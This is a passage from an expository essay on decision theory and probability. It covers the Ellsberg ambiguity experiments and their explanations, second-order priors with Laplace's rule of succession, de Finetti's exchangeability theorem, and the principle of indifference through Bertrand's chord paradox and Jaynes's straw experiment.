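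| Box | Contents | Average price, 2-dollar prize | Average price, 20-dollar prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five red, five black | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| 2 | Unknown mixture | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| 3 | A random draw sets the number of red balls, from 0 to 10 | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| 4 | All red or all black, with equal chances | 0.95 | 7.74 |

Boxes 1, 3 and 4 all give a 1/2 chance of winning. A bet on red from box 4, for example, has a 1/2 chance of being certain to win and a 1/2 chance of being certain to lose. Yet only 23 of the 142 subjects gave all three boxes the same price, and 22 of those 23 gave box 2 that price too. Of the 114 who priced boxes 1 and 2 differently, 113 also did not give boxes 1, 3 and 4 the same price.

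So almost everyone who reacted to the missing information in box 2 also reacted to boxes with no information missing. Perhaps they could not combine the two stages of a lottery into one probability. They might instead have understood the arithmetic and disliked two-stage lotteries anyway, but it is hard to see why the number of stages should matter to someone who only wants the money.

The statistician Howard Raiffa answered Ellsberg in 1961 with a different argument. If you are free to choose your colour, you can toss a coin to decide between red and black. Suppose a fraction *q* of the balls in the unknown urn are red. Your chance of winning is then ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*), which is 1/2 whatever *q* is. Halevy's subjects could have done this, yet on average they valued the unknown box about 17 to 20 per cent below the known one. However, the argument doesn't apply to Ellsberg's own questions,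 which fixed the winning colour, and an ambiguity-averse person might say that once the coin has landed, she again holds a bet with an unknown chance.

Experimenters can accidentally provide a similar hedge. Suppose you make two choices from the three-colour urn, and they select one at random to determine your payment. Bets 2 and 3 together give you a chance of ½ × P(black) + ½ × (1/3 + P(yellow)). Since the chances of black and yellow add up to 2/3, the total is 1/2 whatever the mixture, and bets 1 and 4 also give 1/2. An ambiguity-averse subject who noticed this might pick either pair, and the experimenter could misclassify her. *Randomize at your own Risk*, an experimental paper on this difficulty, observes that people tend to consider each decision separately, in which case few would notice. Binmore and colleagues removed the simplest hedge from the last version of their experiment and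 still found little ambiguity aversion.

Ellsberg found that many people kept to the pattern even after someone explained the inconsistency, which suggests it wasn't a slip. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms from the start. Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty and reconsidered. Others broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto". Savage himself stuck to choices that violated his own principle, at least when Ellsberg last asked him. These anecdotes about experts show that understanding the principle doesn't always lead people to obey it, but not how many ordinary subjects would persist. People do give up ambiguity *seeking* easily. Voorhoeve and colleagues cite an experiment by Charness, Karni and Levin in which ambiguity-neutral subjects talked seekers out of it.

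### Suspicion and habit

A stranger who offers you a bet may know more about it than you do, and may have rigged it against you. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in 2009 that people learn to avoid bets whose odds somebody else could manipulate. The habit serves them well in ordinary life, but they carry it into the laboratory, where it does not apply.

Suspicion can be coherent. If a stranger fills a fresh urn for every bet, an agent has reason to expect few black balls when the stranger offers a bet on black, and few yellow balls when he offers a bet on red or yellow. In Ellsberg's example, however, both choices concern the same urn. Its 60 black and yellow balls cannot include both few black balls and few yellow ones, so a suspicious agent who thinks it through should not prefer both bet 1 and bet 4.

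Some evidence supports this explanation. Binmore and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Pulford, who found significantly more ambiguity aversion after drawing subjects' attention to possible deceit. In their own experiment, Binmore and colleagues tried to look honest by assembling a practice deck in front of the subjects, shuffling it by machine and having a subject turn over the winning card. They think these precautions may be one reason they found so little aversion.

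But active suspicion cannot be the whole explanation. Halevy's subjects picked their own colours, so the experimenter had no obvious way to rig the box, and they still put a lower price on the unknown mixture. People might remain distrustful out of habit despite such precautions, which makes the theory hard to refute. But the theory doesn't easily explain the low prices for boxes 3 and 4, because nobody had inside information about those.

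Halevy suggests a different habit, which he and Vincent Feltkamp had proposed earlier. In ordinary life, one unknown fact often affects many outcomes at once. A farmer who plants all her fields with an untested seed will probably see them all thrive or all fail. Similarly, suppose you bet on red twice from the same box, replacing the ball after the first draw. With box 1, you have a 1/4 chance of winning both times, a 1/2 chance of winning once and a 1/4 chance of winning nothing. With box 4, you have a 1/2 chance of winning both times and a 1/2 chance of winning nothing. The average winnings are the same, but box 4 is riskier, so a cautious person has good reason to prefer box 1. That reason doesn't apply to a single draw, but the person may still prefer box 1 out of habit. Unlike distrust, this habit could explain caution about both unknown mixtures and two-stage lotteries.

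### Missing information as a reason

Ellsberg thought the people who persisted might be right. He used the word *ambiguity* for a feature of an agent's information that depends on how much of it she has, how reliable it is and whether it is consistent. An agent might estimate the chance of black at 1/3 and still have little confidence in that estimate. If the stakes are high, she may want to give some weight to how badly a bet could turn out if her estimate is wrong. Several decision rules make this idea precise.

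Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that someone who avoids bets with unknown probabilities is counting the bad possibilities twice, since her estimate of 1/3 already takes them into account. She replies that she knows how little evidence her estimate is based on, and prefers actions whose prospects don't depend on it much. Ellsberg saw no obvious reason to think she would do worse in the long run, but he admitted that the case for her behaviour was not compelling.

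In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) offers a test that could settle such disputes person by person. A choice is irrational for someone if she would be embarrassed to see an analysis of it that she could have done herself. Gilboa's students never defended choices that had changed only because a question was worded differently, so he calls that inconsistency irrational. Hardly anyone is embarrassed at failing to play perfect chess, so that failure is generally not irrational. By this standard, Savage's choices about the urns were rational for him, because he understood the objection and was not embarrassed by it.

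Gilboa acknowledges that, awkwardly, the test counts people who cannot follow the analysis as rational, because it will not embarrass them. A subject who is not embarrassed by violating the sure-thing principle may have considered and rejected it, as Savage did, or may not have understood it.

Missing information doesn't explain well what most of Halevy's subjects did, because their prices also varied between boxes about which they had all the relevant information. It also fits badly with earlier studies, cited by Binmore and colleagues, which found that aversion is stronger when people see the known and unknown bets side by side, since the same information is missing when they consider the unknown bet alone. Habit and trouble with two-stage lotteries probably account for much of the aversion in laboratories, but neither explanation shows that the reflective minority Ellsberg was defending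 is wrong.

### From choices to beliefs

Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe ambiguity aversion as a violation of the hypothesis that subjective probabilities can represent people's uncertain beliefs. The choices alone don't establish this. The derivation from the three-colour urn assumed both that the agent has a credence in each colour and that she prefers whichever bet she thinks more likely to win. The contradiction means that at least one assumption is false, but it could be the second. Ellsberg's cautious agent has a best estimate of 1/3 for every colour and still chooses bets 1 and 4.

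Indifference between bets doesn't reveal beliefs any more reliably. An agent who is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in the unknown urn may have a credence of 1/2 in each color. Ellsberg pointed out that she may instead have no probabilities and compare only the worst outcomes, which are the same for both bets.

People's choices do bear on one argument for the standard theory. Savage recommended the sure-thing principle partly because people accepted it so readily. If careful people understand the principle and still reject it, its defenders cannot rely on its popularity. They need an argument that a payoff common to both options is irrelevant, and the soundness of that argument does not depend on how many people agree with it. Even if everyone preferred bets 1 and 4, that would not settle whether someone who knows only that 60 balls are black or yellow should have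 a credence of 1/3 in black.

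## Putting a probability on the unknown probability

The standard Bayesian argument for a credence of 1/3 in black starts from the fact that the urn could hold any number of black balls from 0 to 60. If an agent spreads her credence evenly over these 61 possible mixtures, the average number of black balls is 30, so her credence in drawing black is 30/90. Her distribution over the possible values of the unknown probability is called a *second-order probability*. It need not be even, since she could favour some mixtures over others and take a weighted average.

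The method also works for the coin of unknown bias. By the Principal Principle, her credence in heads on the supposition that its chance is *p* should be *p*. Her overall credence is therefore the average of the possible chances, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is:

Cr(heads) = Cr(chance is p₁) × p₁ + Cr(chance is p₂) × p₂ + …

If the chance could be any number from 0 to 1, she averages with an integral instead of a sum. A *uniform prior* gives equal credence to ranges of equal width, so she is as confident that the chance lies between 0.1 and 0.2 as that it lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Under this prior, the average chance is 1/2, the same as for a coin she knows is fair. Whether ignorance justifies this prior depends on the principle of indifference.

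The two coins differ as soon as she considers more than one toss. If the chance of heads is *p*, the chance of two heads in a row is *p*², and the average of *p*² over the uniform prior is 1/3.

| Result of two tosses | Coin she knows is fair | Coin of unknown bias, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

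The first toss of the unknown coin is evidence about its bias. If it lands heads, her credence in heads on the second toss rises to (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3, whereas for the fair coin it stays at 1/2. Her credence in ten heads in a row is 1/11 for the unknown coin and 1/1,024 for the fair one.

This difference can be worth money. Suppose she will win 100 dollars if she calls the next toss correctly. She should pay nothing to watch a practice toss of the fair coin. With the unknown coin, calling whichever side the practice toss showed raises her credence in winning from 1/2 to 2/3, so she should pay up to 16.67 dollars to watch it.

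### The rule of succession

The general result is the *rule of succession*, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. According to this rule, after *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). In *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt derive it by assuming that each toss independently has the same unknown chance of heads and that the prior over that chance is uniform.

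If the chance is *p*, any particular sequence of *k* heads and *n* − *k* tails has a probability of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Conditionalisation divides the average probability of that sequence followed by another head by the average probability of the sequence alone:

Cr(heads next | k heads in n) = ∫ pᵏ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp / ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. A standard result is that the integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ over that range equals a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. Substituting this into the numerator and denominator gives (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

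You can also get the answer without calculus by dropping a marker at random on a line, then dropping another point at random for each toss. A point counts as heads if it lands to the left of the marker, so the marker's position represents the unknown chance of heads. After *n* tosses, the marker and the *n* points divide the line into *n* + 2 gaps, and the next point is equally likely to fall in any of them. If *k* points lie to the left of the marker, then *k* + 1 of the gaps do too, so the chance that the next toss is heads is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

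Laplace's own example made the rule notorious. He dated the start of history to 5,000 years ago, counted 1,826,213 sunrises since then, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. Zabell (1989) remarks in *The Rule of Succession* that Laplace has perhaps received more ridicule for this than for anything else he wrote. His arithmetic is correct, but the rule's assumptions don't fit sunrises. The philosopher John Norton notes that Laplace treated sunrises as independent events. Anything that stopped the sun from rising tomorrow would probably stop it the day after as well. Anyone who knows why the sun rises also has much better evidence than a count of past sunrises.

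The rule also holds for finite populations. Suppose a forest has 10,000 ravens, and a biologist thinks every possible number of black ones is equally likely. She tags 100 at random and they are all black. As C. D. Broad showed in 1918, her credence that the next one she tags is black should be 101/102, whatever the size of the population. But her credence that all 10,000 are black should be only 101/10,001, or about 1 per cent. According to Zabell, Broad's contemporaries saw this as a serious setback for the attempt to justify induction by probability, because scientific laws are claims about every case.

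### Seven heads in ten tosses

Statisticians often use a more flexible family of priors, the *Beta distributions*. Each has two positive parameters, *a* and *b*, and gives a chance of *p* a weight proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the credence in heads on the next toss is:

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore works like a record of *a* imaginary heads and *b* imaginary tails, which the agent adds to the real ones. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), which turns the formula into Laplace's rule. Beta(½, ½) favours coins with a strong bias in either direction. Beta(50, 50) puts about 95 per cent of its weight on chances between 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows the credence in heads on the next toss under each prior.

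| Prior | Before any tosses | After 1 head in 1 toss | After 7 heads in 10 | After 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| Beta(½, ½) | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.700 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.682 |

All three agents begin with a credence of 1/2. After seven heads in ten tosses, an agent with the uniform prior values a ticket that pays 100 dollars on heads at about 67 dollars, and an agent with Beta(50, 50) values it at about 52. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, they are less than 2 dollars apart. (Not every pair of priors comes together like this.)

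The ten tosses don't show which prior was right. For a coin from someone's pocket, Beta(50, 50) if anything gives too much probability to large biases, because heavily biased coins are rare. The uniform prior is more sensible for a drawing pin, which can land point up or on its side. Both judgements rest on what people already know about coins and pins. With a wholly unfamiliar object, people have the least basis for choosing a prior, yet that choice accounts for most of the 15-dollar difference.

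### De Finetti's theorem

So far the agent has believed that the coin has a chance of heads. De Finetti denied that chances exist, so he could not take talk of an unknown probability literally, but he found a way to keep the calculations.

His starting point was a judgement about the tosses themselves. An agent regards a series of tosses as *exchangeable* if her credence in any sequence depends only on how many heads it contains and not on their order. For example, she has the same credence in heads-heads-tails as in tails-heads-heads. De Finetti's representation theorem concerns a series that could go on for ever. If she regards such a series as exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every particular sequence of *n* tosses with *k* heads:

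Cr(sequence) = ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p)

Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, explains that exchangeable beliefs can be represented as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. The agent's credences are the same as those of someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads and has μ as her prior over that chance.

A subjectivist can therefore speak of "the unknown probability of heads" without believing in chances. She needs only credences about observable tosses and the judgement that their order is irrelevant. She may interpret *p* as the long-run proportion of heads, since exchangeability makes her certain that this proportion converges, or she may treat *p* as only an aid to calculation. In his 1974 preface (reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*), de Finetti described the result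 as a bridge between his approach and the older one.

Someone can have a prior over chances without having thought about them. Suppose she predicts each toss by Laplace's rule. Her credence in heads, tails, heads, heads is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. Her credence in heads, heads, heads, tails is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is also 1/20. Her predictions are exchangeable and exactly match those of a uniform prior. Some statisticians prefer to start with predictions. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) reviews this approach, in which they reason directly about future observations, with or without a model of hidden quantities behind them.

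An agent might instead treat every possible *sequence* as equally likely. Eagle considers a process with two outcomes, A and B, that will occur nine times. If each of the 512 possible sequences has the same probability, then after eight Bs in a row the probability of a ninth is still 1/2. The agent then has the same credences as someone certain that the process is fair, even though she may have meant to express ignorance.

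De Finetti's formula does not fit every exchangeable series. In the earlier example of a bag with five black and five white balls, every order of colours is equally likely, but each black ball the agent removes makes another less likely, which never happens when she averages over unknown chances. A finite version of the theorem covers such cases by replacing the coins with urns. For a series of *n* draws, the agent has credences about which of *n* + 1 urns she is emptying, each with a different number of black balls. Zabell prefers this version partly because the unknown quantity is just the proportion of black balls, which removes the objections that Keynes and others made to "unknown probabilities".

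But exchangeability is often a false assumption. If an archer misses five shots and then hits five, this suggests that she is improving, while the reverse order suggests that she is tiring. The stranger with the bag may also be choosing each object in response to the last, in which case a toothpaste tube that comes before the jellyfish may not support the same conclusions as one that comes after it.

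### How firmly a credence holds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the *weight* of evidence, which Keynes used to tell his two urns apart, with its *balance*, or whether it favours one hypothesis over another. An agent's evidence about the two coins is equally balanced, but her evidence about the fair one has more weight. On the second-order view, the coins differ in how far new evidence would move her credence. In the 1970s the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced the term *resilience* for a credence's resistance to such change. In a simple version of his measure, you choose a set of possible findings, work out the largest change any of them would cause in the credence, and subtract it from 1.

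Suppose the possible findings are the results of the next ten tosses. Ten heads would leave the credence in heads at 0.5 for the fair coin, so its resilience is 1. The same result would raise the credence to 0.545 under Beta(50, 50), giving a resilience of about 0.95, and to 0.917 under the uniform prior, giving a resilience of about 0.58.

This gives Bayesians a good reply to the complaint that one number cannot describe both knowledge and ignorance. They can agree and point out that the agent's state of mind also includes her credences about sequences of tosses and about what she would expect after each possible result.

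But resilience is an imperfect guide to the amount of evidence. An agent who starts with a uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads and sees 49 heads in 98 tosses ends up with a Beta(50, 50) distribution. Another agent adopts Beta(50, 50) on a hunch. They have the same credences about all future tosses, and those credences are equally resilient, but only the first agent has any evidence. Extra evidence can also make a credence less resilient. Suppose someone who is nearly certain that a coin is fair learns that it came from a joke shop that stocks only two-headed and two-tailed coins, in equal numbers. She knows more than she did and her credence in heads is still 1/2, but one toss will now move it to 0 or 1.

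### Where the weights come from

In one of Halevy's experiments with boxes of coloured balls, a random draw set the number of red balls, so the second-order probabilities were known chances. Nobody has described such a process for the coin of unknown bias, so the agent's prior over the chances is another opinion formed without evidence, and a very detailed one. The uniform prior makes her exactly 10 per cent confident that the chance of heads lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and gives her a credence of 1/11 that exactly seven of ten tosses will land heads. Anyone who thinks a precise credence in heads is arbitrary has at least as much reason to think these credences are arbitrary.

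She may also be unsure which prior to use. Savage worried in 1954 that second-order probabilities would lead to an endless hierarchy, with a third order to express doubts about the second and so on. Mathematically, the regress is harmless. Suppose she would use Beta(50, 50) for a coin from a mint and the uniform prior for one from a workshop that makes biased coins, and her credence in each origin is 0.5. Averaging the two priors gives a single distribution over the chances. She then sees seven heads in ten tosses, which has a probability of about 0.12 if the coin came from the mint and 0.09 if it came from the workshop, so her credence in the mint rises to 0.57. Her credence in heads on the next toss becomes 0.57 × 0.518 + 0.43 × 0.667, or about 0.58.

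So she can stop at any level. But going up a level does not give her the missing evidence, because the even split between mint and workshop needs support just as much as the original prior did.

Critics also suspect that averaging loses information. A credence of 1/2 in heads doesn't show how widely the possible chances are spread, but the agent still has the whole distribution and uses it whenever she predicts a sequence or learns from a toss. If she maximises expected value, the spread makes no difference to her on a single bet, so this approach doesn't justify a preference for Ellsberg's known urn. Her distribution also doesn't record whether she based it on 98 tosses or a hunch. Defenders of imprecise credence want to represent that difference, and they do so by keeping many priors, usually without weighting them.

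### Amy's package

The unknown probability in these examples has been a chance or a proportion, but it could also be an *evidential probability*, the degree to which someone's evidence supports a proposition. On one view, every credence is just a thought about an evidential probability. Being 50 per cent confident of rain, on this view, is believing that rain is 50 per cent probable on your evidence. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) defends a version of this view. One attraction is that it could explain why credences should obey the probability axioms. Someone who is 75 per cent confident of rain and 75 per cent confident of no rain would have inconsistent beliefs about the probability of rain.

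The best-known objection is the *inscrutable evidence argument*, which Lennertz takes from the philosopher Jason Konek. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the prime number 2⁸²⁵⁸⁹⁹³³ − 1 ends in 1 or 3. She knows that a prime this large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't worked out which. A credence of 0.5 that the package has arrived seems reasonable. Yet she does not believe that the evidential probability is 50 per cent. Her evidence settles the last digit, so she believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. (The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, so the prime ends in 1 and Amy has her package.)

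A subjectivist will see nothing odd in Amy's credence. Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* quotes de Finetti as writing that it makes no difference whether we are uncertain about the future, the past or a calculation we are unwilling to do. But Amy's case is awkward for anyone who thinks credences are beliefs about evidential probability.

Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts* that the probability is 50 per cent without believing it. Accepting a claim means relying on it for some purpose. Someone can use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, for example, while believing Einstein's theory instead. In another of his examples, a diner called Zelda keeps recalculating a tip and gets either 45 or 55 dollars each time. Her parking meter is running out, so she settles on 50, although she is sure it is wrong. Amy can likewise use 50 per cent to decide whether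 to ask a neighbour to fetch the package.

Lennertz offers two ways to develop this reply. On the first, accepting a probability counts as having a credence, so Amy has a credence of 0.5 after all. But it is then less clear why credences would have to obey the probability axioms, because accepting inconsistent claims may sometimes be harmless. For example, if Amy accepted both 45 and 55 per cent, she would call the neighbour either way. On the second, only believing a probability counts as having a credence, so Amy merely acts as if she had a credence of 0.5. Lennertz tentatively favours the second.

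This option has a serious drawback, because people reason with moderate confidence about sums they have not done and theorems they have not proved, and much of that confidence would not be credence at all. Lennertz cannot avoid the problem by treating Amy's 0.5 as an average of the two possible evidential probabilities. To take the average, she must give each a weight of 1/2, and those weights express her confidence about the last digit of the prime, which her evidence also settles.

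## Giving equal credence to possibilities the evidence does not separate

An agent who spreads her credence evenly over every possible mixture in an urn, or every possible bias of a coin, relies on the *principle of indifference*. According to this principle, events have equal epistemic (or evidential) probabilities if we have no epistemic reason to discriminate between them (Shackel 2024, *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*). The principle is therefore about what to believe and doesn't imply that the events will happen equally often.

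Shackel thinks the principle must be true because denying it makes no sense. Suppose a pack of cards is well shuffled and you have as much reason to expect the king of hearts as the ace of spades. If the king were still more probable on your evidence, nothing would explain the difference. The principle has also worked well in practice. The physicist Jaynes (1973) points out in *The Well-Posed Problem* that people bet money on poker odds that treat every distribution of the cards as equally probable. James Clerk Maxwell used similar reasoning to predict how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density, and experiments confirmed his surprising answer.

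Keynes, who named the principle of indifference, warned that it could lead to contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book's cover, you have no more reason to expect red than not red, so red gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, blue and black each get 1/2. But the cover can be only one of these colours, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 3/2.

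### Cubes and chords

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2006) explains that the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 centimetre depends on which of the cube's measurements you spread your credence evenly over.

| Credence spread evenly over | Full range | Range if the side is at most 1 cm | Probability |
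|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

A ticket that pays 100 dollars if the side is at most 1 centimetre would be worth 50, 25 or 12.50 dollars, depending on the row, even though the evidence and the event are the same in each.

The philosopher Roger White defends the principle by arguing that such contradictions arise even without it. Suppose your evidence equally supports a side of 0 to 1 centimetre and a side of 1 to 2 centimetres, and also equally supports a face area of 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 square centimetres. A side of 0 to 1 is the same thing as an area of 0 to 1, and a side of 1 to 2 is the same thing as an area of 1 to 4. So an area of 1 to 4 has no more support than an area of 1 to 2, which is absurd, because the wider range includes the narrower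 one and two others that are just as well supported. This contradiction arises without assigning any credences, so the mistake must lie in the judgements about what the evidence supports equally. White's defence is good, but it doesn't show which judgement to give up, and an agent needs to know that before she can use the principle.

In the best-known example, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1888, someone draws a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on a circle. Bertrand asked how probable it is that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. A chord is longer than the side if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre.

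Suppose you fix one end of the chord and spread your credence evenly over its direction. The angle between the chord and the tangent at that end can be anything from 0 to 180 degrees. If you put a corner of the triangle there, the chords longer than the triangle's sides are those that run between the two sides meeting at that corner, at angles of 60 to 120 degrees, so the probability is 1/3. The circle is symmetric, so the probability is the same wherever the fixed end lies.

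You could instead fix the chord's direction and spread your credence evenly over the points where it might cross the radius perpendicular to it. The longer chords cross the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2. Or, since every chord except a diameter has a midpoint of its own, you could spread your credence about the midpoint's location evenly over the area of the circle. The midpoints of the longer chords fill a circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

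All of these constructions are hard to dismiss. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), Shackel rejects the midpoint construction because all diameters share one midpoint and so have a total probability of 0. But diameters also have a total probability of 0 in the other two constructions.

Similar contradictions arise even with finitely many possibilities, though Bertrand blamed the trouble on infinity. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) recreates the puzzle with finite sets of chords. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, describes a diamond-shaped board with 13 squares, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Somebody has chosen one square. If each row has a probability of 1/5, so do the top and bottom squares, which are alone in their rows. Both are in the middle column, so that column must have a probability of at least 2/5. But the board looks the same from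 the side, so there is just as much reason to give each column 1/5.

### How quickly to learn

The choice of description also affects how an agent learns. If she gives equal credence to every sequence of tosses, she can learn nothing about the next toss from earlier ones. If she instead gives equal credence to every proportion of heads, her predictions follow Laplace's rule.

According to *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a defence of the principle, Keynes preferred dividing credence equally among sequences of draws. He reasoned that "one black ball in two draws" covers two possibilities, black then white and white then black, while "two black balls" covers only one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap replied that any good theory of inductive thinking must allow people to learn from experience. For example, someone who has drawn 99 black balls in a row from an urn of unknown make-up should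 expect the next to be black. Carnap therefore divided credence equally among the possible proportions of black balls, and then equally among the sequences within each proportion.

This gives sensible results, but Carnap's reason for choosing proportions was that they allow learning, not that the evidence favours them over sequences. They are also not the only choice that allows it. In 1952 Carnap set out a whole continuum of methods. Suppose there are *k* possible kinds of outcome, and *m* of the first *n* observations were of a particular kind. An agent's credence that the next will be of that kind is:

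(m + λ/k) / (n + λ)

The parameter λ (lambda) can be any number from 0 upwards. The formula averages the observed frequency, *m*/*n*, with the equal starting credence, 1/*k*. It gives the frequency a weight of *n* and the starting credence a weight of λ, so a larger λ means slower learning. The table shows the effect for a coin, where *k* is 2.

| λ | Credence in heads after 1 head in 1 toss | After 7 heads in 10 | After 10 heads in 10 |
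|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (follow the observed frequency) | 1.000 | 0.700 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.955 |
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.545 |
| Infinite (equal credence in every sequence) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

An agent with a λ of 0 becomes certain of heads after one toss lands heads, which is far too quick. An agent with an infinite λ never learns from the tosses. Every value in between corresponds to a Beta prior with both parameters equal to λ/2, so a λ of 100 gives the Beta(50, 50) prior that suited an ordinary coin. Indifference between heads and tails sets the starting credence at 1/2 but doesn't determine λ.

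The starting credence also depends on how the agent divides outcomes into kinds. Suppose she sets λ equal to *k*, which extends Laplace's rule to more than two kinds, and the first book she takes from a shelf is red. Her credence that the next book is red will be 2/3 if she sorts books into red and not red, but 1/2 if she sorts them into red, blue and black.

### Alternatives that cannot be divided

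Keynes tried to prevent contradictions by limiting the principle to alternatives that do not divide into further alternatives of the same form. Spades and non-spades fail this test because non-spades divide into hearts, diamonds and clubs, while spades are a single suit. Giving each suit 1/4 is therefore correct. Keynes's rule also works for Norton's board, where rows and columns divide into squares, so each square should get 1/13.

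The rule works less well for quantities that vary continuously, because any range of values can always be divided into smaller ranges. Giving equal credence to ranges of equal width brings back the problem with the cubes. Norton's example is the colour of visible light, which physicists describe by either wavelength or frequency. The ranges from 400 to 500 nanometres and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide in wavelength, but in frequency the first is 150 terahertz wide and the second about 70. An agent who treats frequencies evenly should therefore find the first range more than twice as probable.

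Even where indivisible alternatives exist, they may be the wrong ones to treat equally. For a series of draws from an urn, the indivisible alternatives are the individual sequences of results. Keynes's rule gives every sequence the same probability, so the agent cannot learn from earlier draws what to expect from later ones.

*On the Principle of Indifference* suggests looking for indivisible alternatives in the physical process. For example, a machine that can launch a coin at ten speeds, with either side up, can make 20 possible tosses. If the coin is perfectly symmetrical, ten of them land heads. If it is biased, the number might be 12, and treating the 20 tosses equally gives heads a probability of 0.6. This answers critics who say that the principle cannot handle biased coins. But someone who doesn't know the coin's bias doesn't know how many of the 20 tosses land heads, so she still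 needs a prior over the possible numbers.

### Straws on a floor

Jaynes thought intuition is an unreliable guide to which events are equally probable, so he proposed applying indifference to whole problems rather than to events. If two problems leave you in the same state of knowledge, you should give them the same answer. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so its answer, if it has one, cannot depend on them. To make the problem concrete, Jaynes imagined someone throwing long straws at a circle on the floor, with each straw that crosses the circle marking out a chord.

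The circle's orientation tells you only that all directions are equally probable, which has no effect on the lengths of the chords. Its size tells you more. Let F(s) be the probability that a straw crossing the circle passes within a fraction *s* of the radius from the centre. The answer to Bertrand's question is then F(1/2). Now draw a smaller circle around the same centre, with a fraction *a* of the original radius. A straw passes within *a* × *s* of the original radius only if it crosses the smaller circle, which has probability F(a), and then passes within a fraction *s* of the smaller circle's own radius. If size makes no difference, the probability of that second step is F(s), as it was for the large circle. So:

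F(a × s) = F(a) × F(s)

The only increasing functions with this property are powers, F(s) = sᶜ, where *c* is a positive number. If *c* is 1, the answer to Bertrand's question is 1/2, and if *c* is 2, it is 1/4. No value of *c* fits the construction that fixes one end of the chord. Since F(1/2) is 1/3 in that construction, F(1/4) would have to be 1/9, or about 0.11, but it is about 0.16.

The probabilities must stay the same wherever the circle lies, and this requirement determines *c*. The probability that a straw lies at distance *r* from the centre is proportional to rᶜ⁻¹. If *c* is 2, for example, straws become rarer towards the centre. But if you slide the circle along the floor, the same straws must also become rarer towards its new centre, and they cannot do both. In Jaynes's calculation, moving the circle a distance *b* changes a straw's distance from the centre from *r* to |r − b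 cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the movement and the line from the old centre to the chord's midpoint. The probabilities stay the same for every *r*, *b* and θ only if *c* is 1, which makes all distances equally probable and gives the answer 1/2.

Jaynes and Charles Tyler tested this by throwing broom straws at a 5-inch circle on the floor. The lengths of the chords from 128 successful throws closely matched the predicted distribution.

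The derivation and the experiment strongly support 1/2 when someone throws straws, but Bertrand did not mention straws. A straw lands where it does regardless of where the circle is. But if you draw a chord by picking two points at random on the rim, moving or enlarging the circle moves the points too, and the answer is 1/3 for every circle. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that Jaynes's three symmetries can yield any of the three classical answers, depending on how somebody selects the chord. Shackel (2007) also objects that Jaynes solved a narrower problem. Jaynes assumed that a chord in one circle lies on the same line as a chord in any other circle that the line crosses, and Bertrand's question does not imply this.

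### Averaging over the methods

Many commentators conclude that Bertrand conflated several questions, one for each way of drawing a chord. Van Fraassen objected that this amounts to abandoning the principle, which was supposed to supply probabilities when the problem gives none. The principle adds little if someone must first say which quantity to treat evenly.

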